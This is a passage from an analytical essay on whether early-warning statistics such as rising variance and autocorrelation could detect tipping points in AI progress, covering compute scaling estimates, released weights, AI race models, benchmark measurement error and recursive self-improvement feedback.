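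Developers do something close to this when they train several sizes of model with one recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, where the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, they fitted

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

and found an average k of 0.168. Cutting compute tenfold therefore lowers ability by about 0.39, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. Each family has only four models, and the scale averages many skills, so a narrow skill could still behave differently.

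*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that the best models reach at a given level of compute on each of six benchmarks. On four of the six, curves fitted to earlier generations also held for later ones. If training larger models had left a lasting effect on the smaller ones that came after, those four curves should have moved. On mathematical reasoning, later models kept scoring above the old curve, which could be hysteresis or have a simpler cause.

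Compute has also gone down at the frontier. According to *AI software progress*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on *post-training* (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) of a smaller model. GPT-5 scores higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, at 2.65 against 2.09. On a plot of ability against compute, this looks like an ability that persists after its cause is reduced, but OpenAI had also changed its methods.

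### Better methods move the curve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better algorithms and data as shifting the whole curve, so that a given ability needs less compute. This shift raises b in the formula above, by about 0.3 a year in Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ operations now, 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁴ again two years after that. Compared with the first model, the second scores 0.69 higher and the third 0.89 higher. The third model beats the second with a tenth of the compute, although nothing in the formula depends on the past. To rule out hysteresis, researchers could compare the third model with one trained using the same methods and compute by a developer that never trained the larger model. Without hysteresis, the two should be equally good.

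Estimates of how fast the curve moves differ widely. Ho and colleagues calculate that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls about sixfold a year, but the figure ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family they use to set k. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, measured how quickly later models catch up by tracking the least compute that any model had used to reach each of several scores. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

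The individual scores gave rates from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Leaving them out lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that claim but still saw the wide spread as a sign that the method was unreliable.

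Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Fall in compute per year | Range given | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | none | 4.9 years |
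| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Efficiency in general | 2–6× | 2–6× | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, mostly initial training | 6× | 1–50× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, as a best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 1 year |
| MIRI | Catching up, as a forecast for the next year | 20× | 2–200× | 9 months |

The estimates disagree partly because Gundlach's figure leaves out better data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for most of the gain. Epoch AI also points out that some improvements help more at larger scale. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who went back to less compute would lose some of that gain.

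The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen most at levels well below the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the requirement for modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000-fold over the period it studied. Methods that all developers shared accounted for only a 7.5-fold drop, and the rest came from particular developers and models.

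For regulators, the result can be hard to reverse. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a legal limit on training compute has to fall as methods improve, and that such limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But no stable state disappears as the curve moves, so variance and autocorrelation provide no warning. The first large model to show an ability does provide one, because smaller models are likely to show it later. The table suggests that a model with a tenth of the compute could do so within a year or take almost five.

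### Smaller models that learn from larger ones

With distillation, a developer's current capabilities can depend on its past training runs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A developer that trains a large model, distils it and then goes back to small training runs can keep much of the large model's ability. A developer with the same methods and budget but no large model to imitate could not do the same.

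This is the closest that scale comes to passing the hysteresis test, although the fall in compute is partly due to how compute is counted. If training BERT took 100 units, training both BERT and the smaller model took 103. Epoch AI notes that published figures usually leave out the larger model's share. If they included it, only developers who can use a larger model that someone else has trained would save compute.

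The ability persists because someone has kept the large model or its output, not because of a restoring force. If every copy disappeared, the next small model would lack the ability. A murky lake, by contrast, stays murky whether or not anyone has a record of how it became so.

Distillation involves no loss of stability, so there is no critical slowing down to detect. The relevant warning is that a capable model exists and its answers can be obtained. Measuring the compute used to train the smaller model would miss this.

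### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or *weights*, people can copy them to their own machines, and the developer has no way to get every copy back. The model will still be available even if the developer deletes the original and changes its policy.

Publishing model weights is a *ratchet*, a mechanism that moves in only one direction. Hysteresis is weaker because it can be reversed. A murky lake clears if nutrients fall far enough, but copies of published weights do not come back by themselves at any level of regulation or compute.

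Releasing a model's weights changes who has the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw access. The model itself has not tipped, because its weights and its score on any test run in the same way are the same the day after release as the day before.

People can also improve a released model. In Epoch AI's table of estimates, a single advance in post-training usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that would add about 0.27 to 0.57, or between six months and a year of frontier progress. This conversion is rough because the two estimates come from different methods. Even so, a model that was safely below a capability threshold at release could cross it later if people who don't follow the developer's safety framework improve it.

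The release is a decision, so the model's test results would not predict it. Outsiders may learn of it in advance if the developer announces its plans. The developer has a better opportunity for early warning, because before publishing anything it can test how far others could improve the model.

### Decisions that nobody reverses

The term "hysteresis" appears in research on AI races. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models two competing labs. Each has a private early-warning system, meaning tests for danger, and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

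The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which labs fear losing their place in the race and so set too high a risk threshold for taking action. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. A lab can make this worse by disclosing only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe, because its rival learns to distrust shared evidence. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify them itself.

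An invented game shows how a trap like this could pass the hysteresis test. Suppose each lab that races adds an expected harm of h to both labs. Racing while the rival holds back wins a lead worth 1, and racing while the rival races avoids a loss of 3 from falling behind. Two racing labs will continue until h exceeds 3, but once both have stopped, neither will start again unless h falls below 1. At h = 2, racing labs keep racing and paused labs stay paused, although each racing lab would be better off by 4 if both stopped. Racing labs would not stop if a warning raised their estimate of h from 1 to 2.

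The trap requires the loss from falling behind to be larger than the gain from getting ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for that, though people playing for points in an experiment are in a very different position from a company's board.

Here racing is a stable state that can become unstable. If one lab paused briefly, it would gain 1 by rejoining the race at h = 2, but only 0.1 at h = 2.9. If labs respond more slowly to weaker incentives, pauses would last longer as the end of the race approached. An observer could in principle see this critical slowing down in the labs' behaviour, but would need many pauses to measure it. It would also be a sign that the labs were about to stop racing, not that a model was about to become dangerous.

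Many decisions persist simply because their cause is still there. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs race because each gains by arriving earlier and bears only part of the added danger. In an illustrative calibration, three labs get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, and a common rule on how much they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. In the model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 doesn't slow them, because it audits safety without limiting speed. The labs' past doesn't need to matter for them to race this way. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason, also in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as saying "We can't pause", because China wouldn't.

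Legal institutions could have hysteresis. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models how large a penalty courts will enforce where people must keep effective oversight of AI. In the model, a quantity c rises as AI improves, and at c = 3.05 a permissive doctrine collapses into one limited to compensation. Lowering c doesn't restore the permissive doctrine while c is above 1.66. The collapse is a fold, so in theory a warning could appear beforehand in the courts' decisions. However, the numbers come from a calibrated model that nobody has tested on a real legal system.

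### If the damage is permanent anyway

A policymaker might reasonably object that, once a dangerous model's weights are public, it is no comfort that the model never had a stable state. On this view, tipping points are frightening because they are irreversible, and anything irreversible deserves the same treatment.

Irreversibility does raise the stakes of a release. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that does 1 unit of harm a month, and that testing would take six months to find it. If the developer can withdraw the model once the flaw is found, the expected harm from releasing it now is 0.6 units. If the developer can't withdraw it and people use it for five years, the expected harm is 6 units. A six-month delay that loses 2 units of benefit is therefore worthwhile only if the model can't be withdrawn. This calculation doesn't require a theory of tipping points, and a government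 could apply it to model weights, published methods or anything else it can't take back.

The same treatment would be a mistake for warning. Someone who manages a lake can sometimes safely keep adding nutrients while watching for slower recovery, like the researchers who stopped fertilising in time. A developer who published increasingly capable models and watched for instability in their scores would see none, however close the harmful release was. Any decision to withhold a model has to rest on tests of what it can do and estimates of what others could add to it.

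The kind of irreversibility also determines what a government can do after a mistake. With hysteresis, it has to push conditions back well past the point where the trouble began, to below 1.66 in the legal example, and a smaller reversal would achieve nothing. When better methods have moved the curve, a limit on compute can still work if regulators keep lowering it. Once weights are public, the remaining options are outside the model, such as repairing software faster or controlling the materials a weapon needs.

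## Slow forcing, noise and short series

Even if successive AI models had a stable state, for instance because each trained partly on real data and partly on its predecessor's output, detecting that state weakening would require a control parameter that changes slowly, noise that disturbs the models, and a long record. The published series of frontier models are poor on all three counts.

### How fast the forcing is

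Researchers can measure time-scale separation by dividing the system's recovery time by the time the control parameter takes to change by an amount that matters. The ratio must be far below 1 for a warning to be useful. In the earlier fold example, with μ falling by 0.01 per time unit, the ratio is 0.005 at μ = 1. By μ = 0.25 the variance has doubled, which gives a warning while the ratio is still only 0.04.

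Ashwin and colleagues put good separation first among the conditions for a skilful warning. They also require small noise, a reliable estimate of the system's stability, and a trend in stability that continues long enough to extrapolate.

For AI, the most plausible control parameter is training compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post about the pace of AI progress, cites an estimate that compute grows three- to fourfold a year, or about tenfold in 22 months. Nobody knows how much extra compute would weaken a stable state, so a tenfold increase is only a rough yardstick.

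Recovery has to happen from one model to the next. If each model inherits a fraction *a* of its predecessor's deviation, the recovery time is 1/(−ln a) generations. The table gives this time as a fraction of 22 months, for generations six and two months apart.

| Fraction inherited | Recovery time in generations | Ratio, 6 months apart | Ratio, 2 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
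| 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

The variance roughly doubles between the first row and the second. When the variance doubled in the fold example, the ratio was 0.04, and here it is 10 to 30 times as large. By the last row, compute would grow at least tenfold while the series was still recovering from a single disturbance.

Shorter gaps between models improve the ratio. Epoch AI lists five Opus models that Anthropic released between November 2025 and July 2026, or one every two months. But models released that close together may share a base model, in which case they are not separately trained. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's November release as an upgrade to existing models.

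Training methods change as well as compute. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress then sped up without faster growth in compute, and attributes this to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A new training method can arrive within months and change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. A series that spans its arrival includes a sudden change in conditions as well as a gradual one.

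### Disturbances and measurement error

Noise helps reveal how stable a system is only if it disturbs the system itself. When a storm muddies a lake, for example, the time the mud takes to settle depends on how stable the lake is. Error from a dirty sensor contains no information about recovery, because it changes the readings but not the water.

Measurement error distorts both warning statistics. If the true deviations have variance V and autocorrelation φ, and each measurement adds an independent error with variance s², the measured variance is V + s² and the measured autocorrelation is

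φ × V/(V + s²)

Suppose φ is 0.7. If the error variance equals the true variance, the measured autocorrelation is 0.35. If better tests then cut the error variance to a quarter of its previous value, the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.56, which looks like a loss of stability even though only the tests have changed. If the tests became noisier instead, the measured variance would rise.

Analysts can separate measurement error from real variation by measuring each model several times, since repeated measurements of one model differ only by error. Some of the remaining variation would still not be noise in the sense the theory needs, because successive entries in a frontier series often come from different companies. In November 2025, three leading developers released models within eleven days. On Epoch AI's general scale of ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, Google DeepMind's Gemini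 3 Pro 153.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 150.0. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about three months of progress at the recent rate. It reflects differences between the companies' methods and budgets, and nothing pulls Google's next model back towards OpenAI's level.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, is the longest consistent series of scores for frontier models. Epoch AI builds it by combining many benchmarks, so researchers can compare models even after individual tests become too easy.

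As of 1 September 2026, Epoch's data contain 18 models that set a record score when they came out. They run from GPT-4, at 126.2 in March 2023, to Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 in June 2026. Epoch also fits a straight line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models, starting in September 2024.

The raw scores of those 13 models have an autocorrelation of 0.70, but this is not good evidence of slow recovery, because the scores rise steadily and any steady rise gives a high value. Thirteen points on a perfectly straight line, with no fluctuations, have an autocorrelation of 0.77. Subtracting Epoch's line from the scores leaves deviations with an autocorrelation of 0.02. This is consistent with separately trained models whose deviations are independent, but with so few points the standard error is about 0.28, so the true value could still be 0.5.

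Measurement error could account for all of the remaining scatter. The deviations from the line have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and Epoch's 90% intervals for these models' scores correspond to an average error of about 1.4 points. The comparison is rough, because some errors affect all models alike and so do not scatter them around the line. Still, there is no clear sign of a disturbance for a model to recover from.

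The errors also grow as models improve. Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores far from those models are less certain. The 90% interval is 3.6 points wide for GPT-5 Pro, which scores 150.3, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. If the errors were independent, the variance they add would have more than tripled in eight months. An analyst who mistook that added variance for noise in the system would see a warning signal that came only from how Epoch fixed the scale.

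Epoch changes the underlying tests too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that it had begun tracking 13 more benchmarks, seven of which feed into the index. Such revisions change old scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 and Gemini 3 Flash 152.9. In the September 2026 data the scores are 153.3 and 151.7, so GPT-5.2 now ranks above Gemini 3 Flash. Each score moved by more than a point, about as much as the records scatter around their trend. The earlier edition also included older models, which may explain part of the difference.

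### Why records look as if they have memory

Epoch fits its trends to record-setting models, which is sensible for tracking the frontier. But a series of records can only rise, which is a problem for early-warning statistics.

Suppose eight unrelated models score 52, 47, 55, 50, 49, 58, 53 and 51. These scores have no trend, and their autocorrelation is −0.33. The best score so far after each model is 52, 52, 55, 55, 55, 58, 58 and 58. That series has an autocorrelation of 0.59, although the models are the same. Each value resembles the one before it because the best score stays the same until a model beats it.

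Listing each record only once, as in the series of 18, removes the repeated values, but it also removes every model that scored below the record. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, so neither is in the series, although both scores are well inside the interval for Claude Fable 5. Similarly, if a researcher logged a lake's water only on days when it was clearer than ever before, the log would contain no murky days and no recoveries.

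Selection also favours positive measurement errors. When several models are about equally good, the one that sets the record probably scored above its true ability. Part of its apparent lead is then error, and the next model has to beat that inflated score to set a new record.

### The 2024 change in trend

The usual test removes the trend before computing anything, which is difficult if the trend has changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. In Epoch AI's analysis of METR's measurements of AI agents, the equivalent speed-up came in October 2024.

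Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and by 15 points a year for the next two, with no noise, and is recorded every three months. A single straight line fitted to the record is about 3.5 points too low at both ends and about 3.5 points too high in the middle. These deviations are three times as large as the real scatter in the Epoch series, and their autocorrelation is 0.78. Autocorrelation in a rolling window would be low while the window lay entirely before the change in slope and high once the window straddled it. An analyst whose record ended soon after the change would therefore see rising autocorrelation, the classical warning pattern, even though the series has no fluctuations.

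Fitting two lines that meet at the change removes the problem if the change happened at one date. Epoch's two-line model fitted better than a single line in about 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how strictly the comparison penalised extra complexity, but Epoch did not compare it with a smooth exponential curve. Its later analysis uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which overlap for several months. Each choice of trend leaves different deviations, and with so few points this can determine whether the autocorrelation seems to rise.

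### METR's time horizons

The other well-known series is closer to what developers' thresholds are about, because it measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

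In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. It remeasured only 14 of the 33 models in its original series, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Ecologists can reanalyse preserved sediment with a better instrument, but outsiders can't retest a model that its developer has withdrawn.

On the new tasks, the measured horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. To extend the trend back to GPT-2, METR had to combine old measurements of early models with new measurements of later ones.

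The software that runs the tests also affects the results. When METR measured the same models on the same tasks with its old software and with a replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. An analyst could mistake errors like these, which move models in opposite directions, for fluctuations in the system.

The uncertainty in each result is large compared with the progress between models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. That interval spans about two doublings, or roughly nine months of progress at the rate since 2023. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR happened to include. This affects all models to some degree, so the scatter between models should be smaller than the interval suggests.

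Intervals also widen near the top of the test. On the old tasks, the upper end of the interval was about four times the lower end for GPT-4 and more than 11 times for Claude Opus 4.5. The ratio for Opus 4.5 fell to about four after METR doubled the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more, so the extra uncertainty had come from a shortage of long tasks. If METR had kept the old tasks, each stronger model would have had a noisier score, and the variance would have risen because of the test.

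METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the larger set "nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results are becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

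The series also has gaps. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it has not measured, and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It tends to prioritize models whose results will help someone assess the risks of autonomous AI. Missing entries make the time between measurements uneven, and the autocorrelation depends on that time. The Epoch records are also unevenly spaced, with those of the reasoning models between 16 and 104 days apart.

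### How many models the test needs

Suppose that all these problems were solved, and that researchers had a clean series of models with a real stable state. They could split the series into an early half and a late half and ask whether the autocorrelation had risen. For a window of n values, the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is approximately

√((1 − φ²)/n)

A true rise in autocorrelation from 0.4 to 0.7 is a substantial loss of stability. With 18 records, 9 in each half, the standard errors of the two estimates are 0.31 and 0.24. The standard error of their difference is 0.39 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The rise of 0.3 is therefore only 0.8 times its standard error, and researchers usually want this multiple, called *z*, to be about 2.

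The table extends the calculation. Its third column gives the chance that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the rise. The last column assumes a new record every seven weeks, the median time a model has stayed on top of the Epoch index since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

| Models per window | z | Chance of detecting the rise | Time to collect both windows |
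|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.8 | 19% | 2.4 years |
| 13 | 0.9 | 24% | 3.5 years |
| 30 | 1.4 | 41% | 8 years |
| 60 | 2.0 | 64% | 16 years |

Even after 16 years, the test would miss about a third of such rises. Sixteen years is also optimistic, because records have sometimes come more slowly. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led for about a year. At the average pace from March 2023 to June 2026, collecting 120 records would take about 23 years.

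Small samples also bias the estimated autocorrelation downwards by about (1 + 3φ)/n. With 9 models per window, a true value of 0.4 would appear on average as about 0.16 and a true value of 0.7 as about 0.36, so a true rise of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2. Removing a trend usually biases the estimates further. Sliding the window one model at a time produces more estimates, but they reuse the same 18 models and so add little information.

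AI models reach capability thresholds in less time than that. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold within a year and a half of the company's April 2025 framework update, and Epoch's data contain only ten new records from that period.

### Longer records in climate research

Climate researchers have much longer series and still disagree about what the signals mean. Boers's Greenland series has one value every five years, so a thousand years between two abrupt warmings would give 200 values, compared with 18 in the whole Epoch index.

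Long time series alone have not settled the debate, described by Ashwin and colleagues, over how much slowing down can predict. They warn that researchers can find accurate signals before past tipping points by choosing which quantity to analyse, how to filter it and how large a change counts as an alarm, but the same choices may fail on future events. Someone searching the history of AI for signals would have as much freedom, because they could choose the benchmark, the developers and whether to count only record scores. The selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings found would also arise if the search began with abilities already known to have jumped.

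Ashwin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations and tested their forecasts on the first 100 that tipped and the first 100 that did not, so they could count both missed warnings and false alarms. Frontier AI has only one history, and nobody has identified a loss of stability in it, so researchers have no comparable way to measure how often a proposed signal is wrong.

### Data that could settle it

A different kind of data would help more than extending the existing series. Masuda's variance method starts fitting only after eight values of the control parameter and needs three strong results in a row, so it cannot raise an alarm before the tenth value. At 100 measurements per value, that is 1,000 measurements. If each measurement needed its own frontier model, no developer could afford them, and the spread across seeds would not measure recovery anyway.

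A researcher could use far fewer models by introducing a disturbance instead of waiting for one, as in the experiment suggested earlier, which plants a fault in one model's training data and follows its successors. Suppose the fault lowers a model's score by 10 times the ordinary scatter between runs. If successors inherit 40% of the fault at a small scale and 70% at a larger one, the remaining gaps are 4 and 7 times the scatter. Suppose also that each scale has two pairs of successors, and that each pair has one successor with a faulty predecessor and one with a normal predecessor. The difference between the gaps then has a *z* of about 2.1. This design takes 8 successors and 8 predecessors, or 16 models, compared with 120 for the frontier series.

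The fault must be small enough that the models respond to it as they do to smaller ones, because the theory of slowing down covers only small deviations. Researchers could check this by planting faults of two sizes and testing whether successors inherit the same fraction of each.

Some improvements would be much easier for developers. They could keep one set of tests unchanged across generations, run it several times on every model, and include models that never set a record. They could also keep old models available so that researchers can measure them again when the tests change. These steps would let researchers separate measurement error from real differences between models, which they can't do with the published series, though they wouldn't create a stable state where there isn't one.

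## Feedback from AI to AI research

A deviation in one model's test scores has little effect on the next model's scores, so there is no recovery rate to measure. Early-warning theory is more likely to apply to AI research, because AI systems now help to develop their successors. A gain this year can produce further gains next year, and this kind of feedback can have a true tipping point.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In early-warning theory, the state variable would be the pace of AI progress, not the level of capability, and the control parameter would be how much AI contributes to research. While that contribution is small, the pace returns to normal after a lucky discovery or a failed project. If it becomes large enough, there is no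 longer a normal pace to return to, and faster progress sustains itself.

Two simple models of this feedback put the tipping point in the same place, but only one predicts that the pace would recover more slowly near it.

### Gains that carry over

Suppose that researchers and computers produce b units of progress in every period, and that each unit of progress in one period also yields m extra units in the next, because it gives researchers better tools. Then

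pace(next) = b + m × pace(now) + noise

If m is below 1, the pace settles at b/(1 − m). A lucky discovery that raises the pace by one unit in this period raises it by m units in the next and m² in the one after. m is therefore the loop gain from earlier, so the autocorrelation is m and the variance is σ²/(1 − m²). At m = 1 the effect of a lucky discovery never fades, and the pace rises by b every period even without one.

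This *carry-over model* has a stable state, a restoring force that weakens, and a threshold at which the stable state disappears. In principle, a developer who watched the pace of progress closely enough could detect the threshold before reaching it.

An infectious disease behaves similarly. Its *reproduction number* is the number of people one infected person infects in a population with no immunity. Below 1, outbreaks that start from imported cases die out, and above 1 the disease can spread. O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence and leading indicators*, worked out how variance and autocorrelation should behave as falling or rising vaccination slowly moves the reproduction number through 1. In their simulations, these signals predicted the elimination of an established disease very well, but the emergence of a new one was much harder to detect.

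Disease emergence is the closer parallel, because AI research would also approach its critical value from below. There are few infections close to emergence, so chance matters a great deal, health authorities miss many cases, and the equations for small fluctuations become unreliable.

Imported cases also blur the threshold. If a few keep arriving, O'Regan and Drake's simplest model has a single stable level of infection, which rises smoothly as the reproduction number passes 1 and levels off because the disease runs out of people to infect. If AI research has similar limits, crossing its critical value could look like a steep but smooth speed-up.

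The signal can be stronger in epidemics than in the carry-over model. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, a review by Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021), reports that the variance in a common model of emerging disease is proportional to 1/(1 − R)², where R is the reproduction number. The variance rises 25-fold as R goes from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with about fourfold in the carry-over model, because each extra case adds its own randomness. The average number of cases rises fivefold, as does the standard deviation, so an analyst who tracked their ratio would see no change.

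Epidemiologists have far more data than AI researchers, but still little direct evidence of slowing down. Tredennick, O’Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, report that few studies document it in observed diseases. Southall and colleagues add that real epidemics do not show the strict time-scale separation that the formulas assume.

A disease can also pass its threshold without anyone noticing. In *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016) point out that the reproduction number may already be above 1 when introductions of a pathogen have not yet caused an outbreak. After an outbreak, authorities have to return conditions to what they were well before it began, because the disease had crossed the threshold some time earlier. The carry-over model has a similar delay. At m = 1.05, the effect of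 a lucky discovery grows by only 5% per period and takes 14 periods to double, so runaway growth would look like ordinary variation for a while.

### Discoveries that get harder

The carry-over model leaves out a familiar feature of research, which is that discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include this by adapting an equation that economists have long used for innovation. A simple version is

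γ = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Its growth rate, γ, is the pace of progress. R is research effort, λ sets how much progress speeds up with extra effort, β sets how fast discoveries get harder, and c is a constant.

Suppose that AI does all the research. Effort then depends on how much compute the AI researchers have and how good their software is, so R = E·A, where E is compute growing at a steady rate e. Research effort grows at a rate of e + γ. This speeds up progress in proportion to λ, while the growth of A slows it down in proportion to β, so

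dγ/dt = γ(λe − (β − λ)γ)

The pace stops changing at

λe/(β − λ)

This steady pace exists only if λ is smaller than β, meaning the loop gain r = λ/β is below 1. If r is above 1, research effort grows faster than discoveries get harder, and progress keeps accelerating even with fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

So far the two models agree. In both, the pace with feedback is 1/(1 − loop gain) times the pace without it, and the stable state disappears when the gain reaches 1. To find the recovery rate, suppose that the pace differs from its steady value by a small amount y. Dropping the y² term, as in the fold calculation, leaves

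dy/dt = −λe·y

The recovery rate, λe, does not depend on β, so it does not fall as r approaches 1. Cunningham and colleagues do not report this result, but it follows from their general equation for the growth rate when AI does the research.

With λ = 0.6 and e = 0.5 per year, lowering β from 1.2 to 0.7 raises the steady pace from 0.5 to 3, so software goes from improving 1.6-fold a year to improving 20-fold a year. At both paces, a disturbance takes 3.3 years to shrink by 63%. The table compares the two models, using yearly measurements and yearly periods.

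| Loop gain | Pace compared with no feedback | Autocorrelation if gains carry over | Autocorrelation if discoveries get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.67 | 3× | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.86 | 7× | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The recovery rate equals (β − λ) times the steady pace. As β falls from 1.2 to 0.7, β − λ falls from 0.6 to 0.1 while the pace rises sixfold, so the last column stays flat. An unexpected breakthrough puts software ahead of compute, and progress then slows until compute catches up. How long that takes depends on how fast compute grows, not on how close the loop is to running away.

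Rising variance could still mislead an analyst. If a typical disturbance changes the pace by a fixed percentage, the variance of the pace rises 36-fold from the first row to the last, even though recovery from disturbances does not slow.

The model can also produce the opposite false alarm. If β stays at 1.2 and compute growth drops from 0.5 to 0.1 a year, the steady pace falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the recovery rate from 0.3 to 0.06. The autocorrelation rises from 0.74 to 0.94, which an analyst would read as a textbook warning of runaway progress even though progress was slowing.

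Slowing down can return if AI revenue pays for compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which more capable models bring in more money to buy chips. If compute growth consists of a fixed part e₀ and a part proportional to γ, the recovery rate becomes λe₀. If AI revenue accounted for 0.4 of the 0.5 growth in compute, the recovery rate would be 0.06 instead of 0.3. A slower recovery would then mainly reflect how little of the growth in compute came from outside the loop.

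So whether a warning exists depends on which equation describes AI research. The equation that gives no warning has better support from other industries, since economists have found in fields from agriculture to semiconductors that steady progress needs ever more research. But the exact cancellation holds only while λ stays constant and compute grows steadily, and neither is guaranteed.

### A fold model of the "AI singularity"

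A June 2026 preprint applies a fold directly to AI. Shen (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping*, offers a model of the *AI singularity*, the popular name for a point after which AI progress runs away. The equation is

dX/dt = F − aX(1 − pX)(1 − qX)

X is AI capability, and F is an outside push, such as investment and compute, that rises steadily. The expanded equation has a −aX term that holds capability back, a larger X² term that represents feedback, and an X³ term that limits growth. The X³ term disappears if q is zero.

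In an example without the limiting term (q = 0), Shen finds that the stable state vanishes after about 270 units of time. This version would give a very clear warning, because the recovery rate falls from 0.4 at the start to 0.2 at time 200 and 0.1 at time 250. After the fold, X lingers for about another 44 units of time and then goes to infinity. When q is above zero, X rises quickly and then levels off. Shen concludes that the infinite growth comes from leaving out the limiting term and is not a necessary part of tipping.

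The warning depends entirely on the term −aX, which Shen interprets as the constraints and difficulties that impede AI progress. But such obstacles slow progress, whereas −aX reduces capability that already exists. If the outside push stopped well before the fold, X would shrink to zero in Shen's equation, but real models would keep their abilities if developers stopped investing. The term would be easier to defend if X were the pace of progress, which would fall without investment.

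Shen acknowledges that X is an idealised variable, neither an empirically calibrated measure of AI nor derived from engineering principles. The model also assumes that the outside push rises linearly, whereas compute has grown exponentially. The preprint therefore shows that people who speak of a singularity could be describing a fold, but it offers no evidence that they are.

### How strong the loop is now

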